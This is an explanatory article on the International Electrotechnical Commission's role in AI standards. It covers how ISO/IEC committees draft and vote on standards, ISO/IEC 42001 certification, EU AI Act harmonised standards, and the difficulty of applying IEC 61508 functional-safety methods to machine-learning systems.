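# The International Electrotechnical Commission and Its Role in AI Standards

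## How the IEC makes standards and how it came to work on AI

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), based in Geneva, publishes international standards for electrical and electronic technology, from power stations and medical scanners to refrigerators. It also runs systems for testing and certifying products against those standards. It has 92 member countries, and about 75 more take part through a programme for industrialising countries. The IEC runs the main international committee for standards on artificial intelligence jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

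A technical standard is a written agreement on matters such as the dimensions of a plug, the test a fuse must pass, or the records a company keeps about its software. Publication by the IEC does not make a standard compulsory, but many firms have little choice in practice. A buyer may write the standard into a contract, an insurer may ask for it, and lawmakers often refer to a standard instead of drafting the technical detail themselves. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, a government that regulates a product should also normally start from the relevant international standard, and trading partners can challenge a rule that departs from it. The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, the rulebook for ISO and IEC technical work, refers to this special status at the start (ISO/IEC, 2026). The status explains much of the procedure, because a standard counts as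 international in this sense only if it was developed through an open and impartial process based on consensus.

### From the hertz to machine learning

The IEC held its first meeting on 26 June 1906, after several years of discussion among British, American and other engineering institutions. Lord Kelvin became its first president. Much of its early work concerned measurement. It promoted units such as the hertz and the gauss, and a system of units that later developed into the SI. It published a multilingual dictionary of electrical terms in 1938 and moved from London to Geneva in 1948.

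The IEC traditionally handled electrical technology and ISO nearly everything else, but computers did not fit this division, and both organisations had committees on computing. In 1987 they merged that work into a joint technical committee for information technology, JTC 1. Its documents carry both names, which is why AI standards have the prefix "ISO/IEC".

At a 2017 meeting in Vladivostok, JTC 1 resolved to set up SC 42, a subcommittee on AI. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the same resolution appointed Wael William Diab, an American, as chair, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018. SC 42 writes general AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees that are bringing AI into their fields. Because of this advisory role, it has a very long list of partner committees, including those for railways, radiotherapy equipment and lifts.

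The IEC also took up AI on its own. Its 2018 white paper, *Artificial Intelligence across Industries*, looked at AI in homes, factories, transport and energy, and the standards these uses would need. At about the same time, the IEC formed an evaluation group, SEG 10, on the ethics of autonomous and AI applications. Such groups can recommend new work but cannot write standards, and they normally last 18 to 24 months.

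The IEEE, a US-based professional association of engineers, runs a parallel programme. It began with ethics in system design and now extends to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. USNC Current's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an issue of the US national committee's newsletter, lists IEEE projects on a framework, interfaces and benchmarks for agents.

### Who decides

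Each member country has one national committee, which brings together manufacturers, government agencies, laboratories and users, and casts the country's vote. The Standardization Management Board oversees the technical work. It creates technical committees, appoints their chairs, decides which committee handles a contested subject and hears appeals. Vimal Mahendru chaired the board at the end of 2025, according to Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025). ISO has a board with the same functions, and the two boards share oversight of JTC 1. If a country has separate members in ISO and the IEC, they must agree on a single delegation and a single vote.

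A country that wants to participate fully in SC 42 joins as a participating member, or P-member. It must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. If it misses a ballot on a draft and does not respond satisfactorily to a reminder, it becomes an observer. Observers receive the documents and can attend meetings and comment.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides the secretariat, and Diab's term as chair runs until the end of 2027. The chair has no vote and may not act for a country. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating countries, 16 observing countries and six published documents in SC 42. The committee has produced far more since then, and ISO now lists 58 of the committee's standards as contributing to the UN's development goals.

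Working groups draft the standards. SC 42 has five of its own, on foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, applications and computational methods. It also has joint working groups with committees that specialize in particular fields, including one with the IEC subcommittee responsible for IEC 61508, the basic standard for electronic safety systems.

### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC 5259-4, a standard on processes for keeping up the quality of machine-learning data, shows how long the path can be. SC 42 agreed to put the proposal to a ballot in April 2020 and approved a project plan that October. The standard came out in 2024. Since 5 October 2026 a single set of rules has applied across ISO, the IEC and JTC 1, and a similar draft would now go through these steps:

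- **Proposal.** P-members vote for 12 weeks, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Two thirds of those voting must agree, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five of the countries in favour must also nominate experts to do the work.
- **Working draft.** The experts write a text in a working group until they reach consensus. This step has no fixed length.
- **Committee draft.** Members comment for at least eight weeks, and the committee must answer every comment. The chair judges when there is consensus, which means the absence of sustained opposition from any important interest. It does not mean unanimity. A chair can skip this step if the experts already agree.
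- **Enquiry.** All member countries, whether or not they belong to the committee, vote for 12 weeks. A draft that passes and needs no technical change goes straight to publication.
- **Approval.** Otherwise the committee revises the text and all countries vote again, for six weeks. Nobody can make technical changes to the draft at this point.
- **Publication.** The central office publishes the text within six weeks.

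The set periods add up to 44 weeks. Most of the remaining time goes on drafting and on answering comments.

A committee can also choose a lighter kind of document than an International Standard. A Technical Specification (TS) suits a subject that is still developing or a draft that fails to win approval as an International Standard. SC 42 is using this form for its guidance on the risks of generative AI, ISO/IEC TS 25568. A Technical Report (TR) only provides information, like the one SC 42 approved in 2022 on the environmental sustainability of AI systems.

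| | International Standard | Technical Specification | Technical Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | May contain requirements | May contain requirements | Information only |
| Who votes on the final text | All member countries | P-members of the committee | P-members of the committee |
| Votes needed | Two thirds of P-members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Two thirds of P-members' votes | Simple majority of P-members' votes |

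The 2026 Directives confirm that the double condition for an International Standard applies at both the enquiry and the approval ballot. Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes submitted without technical comments.

Suppose 23 P-members vote for a draft and 9 vote against. The share in favour is 23 out of 32, or 72%, which meets the two-thirds requirement. But the share against is 28%, more than the quarter allowed, so the draft fails. If eight observer countries also vote in favour, the share of P-members in favour stays at 72%, but the share of all votes against falls to 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, and the draft passes.

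When only P-members vote, a draft needs three quarters of the votes to pass. The two-thirds test matters only when other countries add votes in favour. Those countries can also defeat a draft. A vote of 24 to 8 among P-members passes with exactly a quarter against, but if one observer also objects, the negatives rise to 9 out of 33, or 27%, and the draft fails.

The Japanese Standards Association (JSA) describes a 2026 clarification by ISO's board that, in joint projects, only P-members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds majority. SC 42 leads the joint work on functional safety, so a country that belongs only to the IEC's safety subcommittee can help to block a joint text, but its support does not count towards the majority.

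### Speed, influence and access

The most common complaint is that the process takes too long. USNC Current reported that SC 42 still had no separate project on AI agents in summer 2026, although 99% of 1,000 business AI developers surveyed said they were exploring or building agents. Ecma International, an industry standards body, had already published a protocol for messages between agents. Internet and web standards groups and open-source foundations were working on others.

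The committees have two answers. The first is that haste also carries risks. The article, written by HP employees, warns against locking in immature approaches, and SC 42 is meanwhile amending its existing terminology standard to cover generative AI and agents. The second is the new rulebook. ISO (2026) told its committees that any project that fails to reach the approval stage within 36 months will now lapse automatically, with one extension of up to a year for International Standards. Preliminary projects lapse after 24 months.

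The threat of cancellation may motivate a committee, but the text still has to be written, and several generations of AI models can appear in three years. Once published, a first edition can stand for five years before the committee has to review it. The consortia will probably settle how agents communicate first, and the formal standard will follow. The delay does less harm in a standard on vocabulary or on how a company organises its work.

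Influence is a harder problem because about nine in ten of the people who prepare IEC standards work in industry, and taking part requires travel and a great deal of expert time. For example, people from high-income countries held 15 of the 17 SC 42 officer posts that ISO/IEC JTC 1 listed in November 2024, and people from China and South Africa held the other two.

Defenders of the system point out that each country has one vote whatever its size, and that experts sit in working groups in a personal capacity. Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation have liaison status with SC 42, which lets them appoint their own experts but not vote. These safeguards are real but work best late in the process. By the time every country votes, the people who could afford to attend have usually settled the structure of the text, and a country that dislikes it can only object and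 send comments.

Governments have noticed that shaping standards gives them influence. At a press conference in November 2026, China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards, 29 of them general and 49 for particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing (Xinhua, *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*, 2026). Fu's *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (2026), a Chinese report on the press conference, describes a shift from active participation to leadership. One example is ISO/IEC 5259-4, the data-quality standard. A Chinese standards official said at the press conference that European bodies had adopted it as a technical reference for assessing AI compliance.

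The total is the regulator's own count, includes work still in progress, and covers much more than SC 42. Leading a project gives no control over the vote, but it usually means supplying the project leader and the first draft, so anyone who comments later has to argue against an existing text.

In the United States, industry leads. ANSI, a private body, holds the national seat, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, contributes research and experts and coordinates federal participation. Britain has focused on helping more people take part. Its AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute runs with the national standards body and the national measurement laboratory, offers training and a searchable catalogue. According to techUK, a trade association, the Hub's first three years of work featured on the main stage at the Seoul summit in 2025.

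The last complaint is that citizens may have to pay to read a standard on which a law relies, because the IEC and ISO own the copyright in their standards and sell most of them. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, and Right to Know, an Irish group, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. (A firm that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with an EU law.) The Commission refused, and the two groups went to court. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that such standards form part of EU law, and that the public interest in reading them outweighed the Commission's reasons for refusing. It did not decide whether copyright protects them.

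Many European standards reproduce ISO and IEC text. In 2024 the two organisations sued in the EU's General Court to challenge the European Commission's decision to release standards containing their material. They defend charging for standards on the grounds that sales help pay for writing and maintaining them. This argument has some force for national members, many of which depend on the income. It is weaker for the Geneva offices, which are funded mostly by members' dues, according to the ISO/IEC Directives. Some standards are free to read, and in 2023 SC 42 backed a request to make its basic terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, one of them.

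### The Seoul summit

ISO, the IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, held their first International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. The agenda included influence and access. More than 300 people from 65 countries were due to attend. ANSI's *Advancing AI Standards Collaboration* (2024) had announced the meeting a year earlier, soon after UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation.

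The three organisations made four commitments in a Seoul Statement, which ISO summarised in *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). They promised to bring social as well as technical questions into standards work, study how standards and human rights affect each other, build a more inclusive community around AI standards, and work with companies and governments on training. The summary gives no deadline or measure for any of them. On inclusiveness, Tech.eu observed that the audience in Seoul had come by personal invitation.

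The follow-up so far has been modest and mostly practical. The ITU reported the outcome to its members in January 2026. The three bodies and their partners share an AI Standards Exchange Database, which opened before the summit with more than 700 standards and reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*. In *AI for Good Member States Briefing 2026* (Scarabino, 2026), the ITU promised to add training based on those standards during 2026. In June, ISO and the IEC issued new guidance for their committees on using AI tools to draft standards, including which tools experts may use and who is responsible for the result, according to ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026).

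## What the joint AI standards require and how they gain force

A firm that builds or buys an AI system will mostly deal with the 22 documents and series in the table below. SC 42 wrote most of them, some with other committees. The two on security and privacy come from SC 27, JTC 1's subcommittee on information security.

| Document | Subject | Type and date | What it asks or defines |
|---|---|---|---|
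| **Vocabulary** | | | |
| 22989 | Concepts and terms | International Standard, 2022 | Defines "AI system" and roles such as provider and customer |
| 23053 | Machine-learning systems | International Standard, 2022 | Describes the parts of such a system and the path from data to deployment |
| **Organisation** | | | |
| 42001 | AI management system | International Standard, 2023 | Requires a firm to assess and treat its AI risks |
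| 42005 | Impact assessment | International Standard, 2025 | Guides firms in judging effects on people and society |
| 42006 | Certification bodies | International Standard, 2025 | Requires auditors to be competent in AI |
| 23894 | Risk management | International Standard, 2023 | Adapts the general risk standard, ISO 31000, to AI |
| 38507 | Governance | International Standard, 2022 | Explains what boards remain accountable for |
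| **Data and life cycle** | | | |
| 5259 (series) | Data quality | International Standards, from 2024 | Defines measures such as completeness |
| 8183 | Data life cycle | International Standard, 2023 | Sets out stages from first idea to decommissioning |
| 5338 | System life cycle | International Standard, 2023 | Adds continuous validation to ordinary software processes |
| **Properties and testing** | | | |
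| TR 24028 | Trustworthiness | Technical Report, 2020 | Surveys threats and ways to reduce them |
| TR 24027 | Bias | Technical Report, 2021 | Describes sources of bias and ways to measure it |
| TS 12791 | Treating bias | Technical Specification, 2024 | Gives techniques for classification and regression models |
| 24029 (series) | Robustness of neural networks | Technical Report, 2021; International Standard, 2023 | Part 2 covers mathematical proofs of robustness |
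| TS 4213 | Classification performance | Technical Specification, 2022 | Sets out how to measure and report results |
| 25059 | Quality model | International Standard, 2023 | Adds qualities such as user controllability to the software model |
| TS 6254 | Explainability | Technical Specification, 2025 | Describes ways of explaining outputs to different audiences |
| 12792 | Transparency | International Standard, 2025 | Classifies the information a firm might disclose |
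| TS 8200 | Controllability | Technical Specification, 2024 | Sets principles for taking control of an automated system |
| 42119 (series) | Testing | Technical Specification (part 2), 2025 | Applies software-testing methods to AI |
| 27090 | Security | International Standard, still a draft in 2025 | Covers attacks such as poisoned training data |
| 27091 | Privacy | International Standard, still a draft in 2025 | Covers risks such as leaks of training data |

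Most of these documents advise or inform. None sets a minimum accuracy or a maximum level of bias for every AI system, because the same text must apply to both a spam filter and a cancer-screening tool. Several also took years to complete. SC 42 agreed to ballot a project on explainability in October 2020 and one on transparency a year later, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, and both texts were published in 2025.

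### ISO/IEC 42001, step by step

ISO/IEC 42001 is the most commercially important of the joint AI standards. It is a management system standard, so it covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how a product performs. It shares its structure with ISO 9001 (quality) and ISO/IEC 27001 (information security), so a firm that already follows either one can reuse much of the work.

Take a recruitment firm that has built a model to rank job applicants and uses it for its clients. To meet 42001, it would go through these steps:

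1. It sets the scope: which parts of the business and which AI systems the management system covers. It might include the ranking model and leave out a chatbot that answers applicants' questions.
2. It assesses the risks. The firm writes down its own criteria for what it will accept, then works out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how serious it would be.
3. It assesses the impact on individuals, groups and society, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. This step matters in hiring because a wrongly rejected applicant bears a loss that never appears in the firm's accounts. The findings feed back into the risk assessment.
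4. It chooses controls. Annex A of the standard lists 38, on subjects such as the origin of data, event logs, staff concerns and the duties of suppliers. The firm selects the ones its risks call for and can add others.
5. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the chosen controls and justifies each inclusion and each omission from Annex A.
6. It runs internal audits, using people who are impartial about the work they check, and senior managers review the results.
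7. It corrects failures. If the model starts to reject everyone with a career break, the firm has to deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check that the remedy worked.

The cycle then repeats. A firm can follow all of this without telling anyone, but many want a certificate to show to customers.

### How a certificate comes about

ISO and the IEC write the standard, and independent certification bodies issue most of the certificates. The IEC runs four certification systems of its own, mainly for hardware: electrical equipment, equipment for explosive atmospheres, electronic components and renewable-energy plant. An AI developer that wants a 42001 certificate normally goes to a commercial auditor.

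The audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the firm's documents to see whether the system is complete enough to examine, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether they match what the documents describe. The firm has to resolve any serious gap before it gets the certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

National accreditation bodies check the auditors and evaluate one another. Britain's is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, and the main one in the United States is a subsidiary of ANSI, which also provides SC 42's secretariat. Accreditation bodies judge certification bodies against a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, and since 2025 also against ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules on what an audit team must know about AI and how long an audit should take. SC 42 agreed to ballot the 42006 project only in late 2022, two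 years after approving the plan for 42001, so the first firms got their certificates before there was an international standard for AI auditors.

At the recruitment firm, an auditor would see the risk criteria, the impact assessment, test reports, training records, complaints and the minutes of the meetings where managers approved the model. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the model shortlists 300 men and 216 women, women's success rate is 72% of men's. Under a common American rule of thumb, anything below 80% is a warning of possible discrimination. But the firm's own criteria allow 70%, so the model passes its internal test.

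A good auditor would ask how the firm arrived at 70% and whether it had considered the law, but 42001 contains no figure to compare it with. The auditor would not normally run the model on a fresh set of applications. Nobody measures how many rejected applicants would have done the job well, and even the firm cannot easily find out because it never sees them at work.

### Which AI developers hold certificates

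Large AI companies began announcing certificates within a year of the standard's publication. Amazon Web Services announced one in November 2024 for its Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe services. Anthropic followed in January 2025 with an accredited certificate for its AI management system, issued by the audit firm Schellman. In March 2025 Microsoft announced certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat.

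A certificate's scope determines what customers can infer from it. Amazon Bedrock, for example, gives customers access to models from several developers. Amazon's certificate covers how Amazon manages that service, so a customer cannot infer from it how each developer trained its model. Anthropic's certificate covers the company's policies, testing, monitoring and lines of responsibility. The company has released several generations of models since receiving it, and none of them needed a new certificate.

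Critics say the central weakness is that a certificate shows that a developer follows an orderly process, which can still produce an unsafe model. A developer could record a dangerous capability, discuss it as required, accept the risk under its own criteria and still conform to the standard. Buyers who read "ISO certified" as "tested and found safe" are mistaken, and marketing departments have little reason to correct them.

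There is still a reasonable case for certifying processes. Developers update models often, so a test result can be out of date within weeks, whereas a good process applies to the next version too. Many harmful failures are also organisational, as when someone ignores a complaint or nobody knows which data went into the model. An outside auditor can find these problems without measuring whether a model is safe, which is much harder. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, likewise see an important role for standards in encouraging good practice.

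That case suggests that the certificate is useful evidence that a firm keeps records and acts on them, but weak evidence about any particular model. A customer learns more by also asking for the statement of applicability and the test results.

### The European route

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives some standards a direct legal role. It imposes duties on providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a class that includes many hiring tools. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, lists the requirements: risk management, data quality and governance, logging, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act states these requirements in general terms and relies on harmonised standards for much of the detail.

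The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write these standards. CEN, the European counterpart of ISO, and CENELEC, the counterpart of the IEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. When a standard is ready, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, as the Commission explained to the EU's ombudsman. The presumption of compliance begins when the reference is published and extends only to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. A firm may comply another way, but Adam Leon Smith, who has edited several SC 42 documents, warns that this is more complex and costly.

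Article 17 of the Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system. JTC 21 wrote a separate standard for this, EN 18286, although ISO/IEC 42001 had seemed a natural candidate. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, a study of AI that inspects medical devices, Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran (2025) listed ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards they expected the EU to harmonise.

The two standards have different aims. Under 42001, a firm sets its own objectives and decides which risks to accept. The AI Act exists to protect other people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a provider cannot escape its requirements by setting lenient risk criteria. The draft of EN 18286 therefore defines "quality" as compliance with the provider's obligations under the Act. Leon Smith writes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this definition surprises many newcomers. The draft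 also has an annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights. Modulos' *Your ISO 42001 Certification Won't Make Your AI System Compliant* (2026) states that the Act "regulates products, not organisations". Modulos sells AI-governance software and benefits when firms worry about compliance, but the distinction is sound.

Firms that have adopted 42001 can build on that work. Annexes to the draft match its clauses to those of 42001 and ISO 9001, and *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, from the law firm CMS, predicts that most organisations will adapt their systems rather than rebuild them. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), reports that JTC 21 also accepted a proposal to adopt 42001 unchanged as a European standard, by 21 votes to none with five abstentions.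 Adoption as a European standard does not by itself bring a presumption of compliance, because the standard must also be cited in the Official Journal.

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). EN 18286 was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard gives companies a clearer way to show that they comply with Article 17. For the recruitment firm, which counts as a provider because it built the model, the standard specifies how to organise the work but not how accurate or fair the ranking has to be.

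Other standards cover those questions and have proved harder to write. In September 2025, ETUC reported that the risk-management draft had drawn more than 1,300 comments. JTC 21 had split its trustworthiness standard in two because the work on human oversight, transparency and logging was further along than the work on accuracy and robustness. Drafts on datasets and bias were well advanced, and the cybersecurity text was nearly ready for public consultation. SC 42, the international committee, leads some of this work, including a joint standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, so it still influences European law even where Europe has declined to rely on 42001.

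The standards were originally due in August 2025, a year before most of the high-risk rules were to apply. Their delay contributed to the EU's decision to postpone those rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", cites late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected, along with delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring tools, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The change came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

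The Omnibus also narrows the range of products that count as high-risk. An AI system now performs a safety function under the Act only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient does not qualify, even inside a regulated product. This test is clearer for manufacturers, but the result depends heavily on how they describe a system's purpose.

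The Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, before a harmonised standard was ready. These rules affect the largest AI developers most directly. Models already on the market have two more years to comply. Developers can show compliance through a voluntary code of practice that independent experts wrote and published in July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, accepted the code as adequate.

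Europe's process for writing these standards has also drawn criticism. According to ETUC's newsletter, drafts are confidential while work continues, apart from a public enquiry before adoption. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the work more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The inquiry also examined how inclusive the process was. Secrecy is harder to defend for a standard that may help decide what counts as fair treatment of job applicants than for one that specifies a screw thread.

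### Generative AI and agents

SC 42 began its response to generative AI by drafting amendments to the vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053. ETUC calls these standards "mothers" because so many other documents build on them. The amendments were out for ballot until November 2025, and the committee was still working on them in summer 2026.

Members had only discussed agents in plenary sessions and working groups. The HP employees who described these discussions in the newsletter of the U.S. National Committee of the IEC expected members to add requirements for agents to existing standards and drafts, such as TS 25568 on generative AI risks, rather than start a separate framework. That would keep the terms consistent and spare firms a second management system, but it would work only if the existing standards can be extended enough to cover agents.

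The standards might not suit the recruitment firm if it replaced its ranking model with an agent that searches for candidates, writes to them, requests access to a client's personnel database and passes the scheduling to another company's agent. The HP paper lists unsolved problems that closely match this case: how to authorise an agent that seeks access while it is running, how agents should coordinate, and who is accountable when several systems share a decision. It also questions whether 42001 is suitable for certifying systems that include agents.

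An auditor would find an agent hard to assess because the impact assessment and the list of controls describe a system whose uses the firm could foresee, while an agent's effects depend partly on the tools and data it acquires later. The firm may not even have included the agent in the scope of its management system. According to the same article, organisations disagree about which agents need formal governance and which are just personal productivity tools, and 42001 leaves that decision to the firm.

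Standards on human oversight would help, but they are at an early stage. TS 8200 already sets principles for how a person or another system can take control of an automated one. In April 2023, SC 42 agreed to put guidance on human oversight to a ballot. ISO/IEC 18966, which would contain requirements for how organisations manage that oversight, was still a preliminary project in September 2025. For the hiring agent, such requirements would need to specify which actions need a person's approval and whether approving hundreds of them a day counts as oversight.

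## Why machine learning fits IEC 61508 badly

Unlike the joint AI standards, IEC 61508 limits how often a system may fail. It covers electronic systems such as those that stop a boiler from bursting or a press from closing on someone's hand. The first edition came out in 1998, and the second is IEC (2010). It is a basic safety publication, meaning that other committees build on it. According to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), its first aim is to help those committees write standards for their own products, and its second is to cover safety systems in fields that have no such standard.

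### From a hazard to a number

The analysis starts with the "equipment under control", the machine or plant that could hurt someone, such as a chemical reactor. The reactor's ordinary control system keeps the temperature steady, while a separate safety function monitors the pressure and cuts off the feed if the pressure rises too high. Functional safety is the part of the reactor's safety that depends on protective systems like this one working when needed. Thicker steel walls would also make the reactor safer, but they would count as basic design rather than functional safety.

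Engineers follow a safety life cycle that runs from the first concept to decommissioning. They identify hazards, estimate how often each would arise and how much harm it would do, and divide the necessary risk reduction among the available protections. They then specify, build and validate each safety function. For any later modification, they return to an earlier phase.

Suppose the pressure becomes dangerous 0.1 times a year, or once a decade, and the tolerable rate of explosions is 0.00005 a year, or once in 20,000 years. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.0005, so the safety function may fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000. (A demand is an occasion on which the function has to act.) That puts it in the third of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs):

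| Level | Chance of failure per demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Other protection can lower the requirement. If a mechanical relief valve handles nine out of ten pressure rises on its own, the electronic function is needed only once a century. It is then allowed to fail 1 in 200 times it is needed, which is SIL 2.

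### Why testing is not enough

Hardware wears out at random, but engineers can estimate a valve's failure rate from records of thousands of similar valves. Fitting a second valve helps because the two seldom fail together. Software has only systematic failures, which come from a flaw in design or process and recur until someone removes the flaw. Adding a second copy of the same program doesn't prevent these failures because the copy contains the same flaw.

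The firm could try to measure the software's reliability directly. If the true chance of failure were 1 in 2,000, the chance of passing *n* tests in a row would be (1,999/2,000)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* is about 6,000. The firm therefore needs about 6,000 demands without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that the function meets its target. A single failure raises the total to about 9,500. At one real demand every ten years, 6,000 would take 60,000 years, so the firm has to simulate them. The result then holds only if the simulated demands are representative of real use. If a programmer later changes the software, the results no longer apply to the version in the plant.

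IEC 61508 therefore relies mainly on controlled development. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement through the design and code to a test, and use stricter techniques as the SIL rises. An independent assessor reviews the evidence. The link between these techniques and a particular failure rate is based more on engineering judgement and long experience than on measurement, and machine learning has no comparable history in safety functions. The 2010 edition lists AI as a technique for correcting faults, but recommends against it at SIL 2 and above.

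### Where learned models break the method

Suppose the firm replaces the pressure limit with a neural network that uses temperature, flow and vibration to predict a runaway reaction several minutes before the pressure would reveal it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a Technical Report, describes five problems with checking such a model. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

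Nobody writes a specification for the network's behaviour in advance. The training data and the loss function, which scores the model's errors during training, take its place. If the network cuts off the feed at 140 degrees, an engineer cannot trace that decision to a numbered requirement, and an assessor has no list of requirements to check for gaps. Developers often choose machine learning because nobody understands the physics well enough to write the rules, so requirements tend to be most lacking where the technique is most useful.

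In conventional software, engineers usually give each hazard its own protection and test it separately, but a neural network's responses to different hazards all depend on the same set of learned numbers. If engineers add 500 recordings of blocked cooling pipes to the training data, the retrained network may also respond differently to a broken stirrer, which it used to handle correctly.

Test coverage is also harder to judge. The code for a simple pressure limit has one branch for readings above the limit and another for readings below it, and a tester can confirm that the tests run both. The parts of a neural network do not correspond to parts of the problem, so tests that activate all of them show little about which situations the network can handle.

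Most trained networks always give the same output for the same input, but their behaviour is still hard to predict. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network classify an image differently. A network's correct response at 140 degrees is therefore weaker evidence that it will respond correctly at 141 degrees than it would be for a simple formula.

The last problem is drift. As sensors age and suppliers change their materials, the training data eventually stop representing the plant. Retraining can correct this, but it creates a new version of the model, so the count of 6,000 demands starts again.

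The network might still prevent more explosions than the pressure limit did, but it is difficult to show this beforehand to a standard of 1 failure in 2,000.

TR 5469 suggests tying the data to the hazard analysis. For each hazard, developers check that the test data include enough diverse examples to cover its reasonable variations, and that the model's results stay stable when the inputs vary slightly. For blocked cooling pipes, the data might include recordings at several fill levels and with different sensor faults. Simulation can supply cases that are too dangerous to stage, provided someone has compared the simulator with reality. These checks provide much better evidence than an overall accuracy score, but they give little protection against a hazard that nobody has identified.

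### Usage levels and technology classes

How much of this evidence a firm needs depends partly on what the AI does. TR 5469 gives an example of a classification with six usage levels, applied here to the reactor:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network cuts off the feed |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A network checks the pressure sensor for faults |
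| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make decisions automatically | An AI tool writes code for the shutdown |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | An AI tool helps to develop a display for operators |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network controls the temperature, and so affects how often the pressure rises |
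| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A network predicts when the product will be ready |

The scheme combines these levels with three technology classes. Developers can build and review class I technology using existing functional-safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough on their own, but additional methods can make up for what they lack. For class III, no methods known when the document came out could reduce the risk sufficiently. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes, because the safety function does not depend on the AI. Level D is also the only level at which the example allows a model to keep learning after installation.

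One product can contain components of different classes. The ordinary code library that runs a neural network may be class I while the network itself is class II or III. A network could move to class I if people came to understand its behaviour completely.

The boundary between classes II and III is of limited use. A component belongs in class II if adequate additional methods exist for it, but the developer and the assessor still need to find out whether they do. The scheme names the classes but has no numerical test for choosing between them.

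### Three designs

Because the model is so hard to verify, TR 5469 recommends designing the surrounding system to tolerate the model's failures, and describes three ways to do this.

In one design, a monitor checks the AI and switches control to a conventional backup when something looks wrong. The backup may be a simpler controller or just a switch that turns off the power. Detection is the weak point because neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence. The handover must also come early enough, since cutting off the feed to a chemical reactor does little good if the reaction is already producing more heat than the cooling can remove.

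Another design uses a conventional supervisor to keep the AI's output within limits. The network might choose the most efficient feed rate, for example, while the supervisor caps it at a rate the cooling system can always handle. This works well when engineers can calculate the safe range without the AI. If they set the limits too tightly, the system just follows them and the network adds nothing.

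The remaining option is to run several models and combine their outputs by voting. Suppose three networks each miss 1 dangerous pressure rise in 100, and the system acts when at least two of them raise the alarm. If their failures are independent, the system misses about 1 in 3,400, which meets the target of 1 in 2,000. But if a tenth of each network's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as a gap in shared training data, those failures alone make the system miss 1 in 1,000, which is too many. TR 5469 recommends using different teams, data, labelling rules and sensors to make shared failures less likely, but showing that they are rare enough is much harder.

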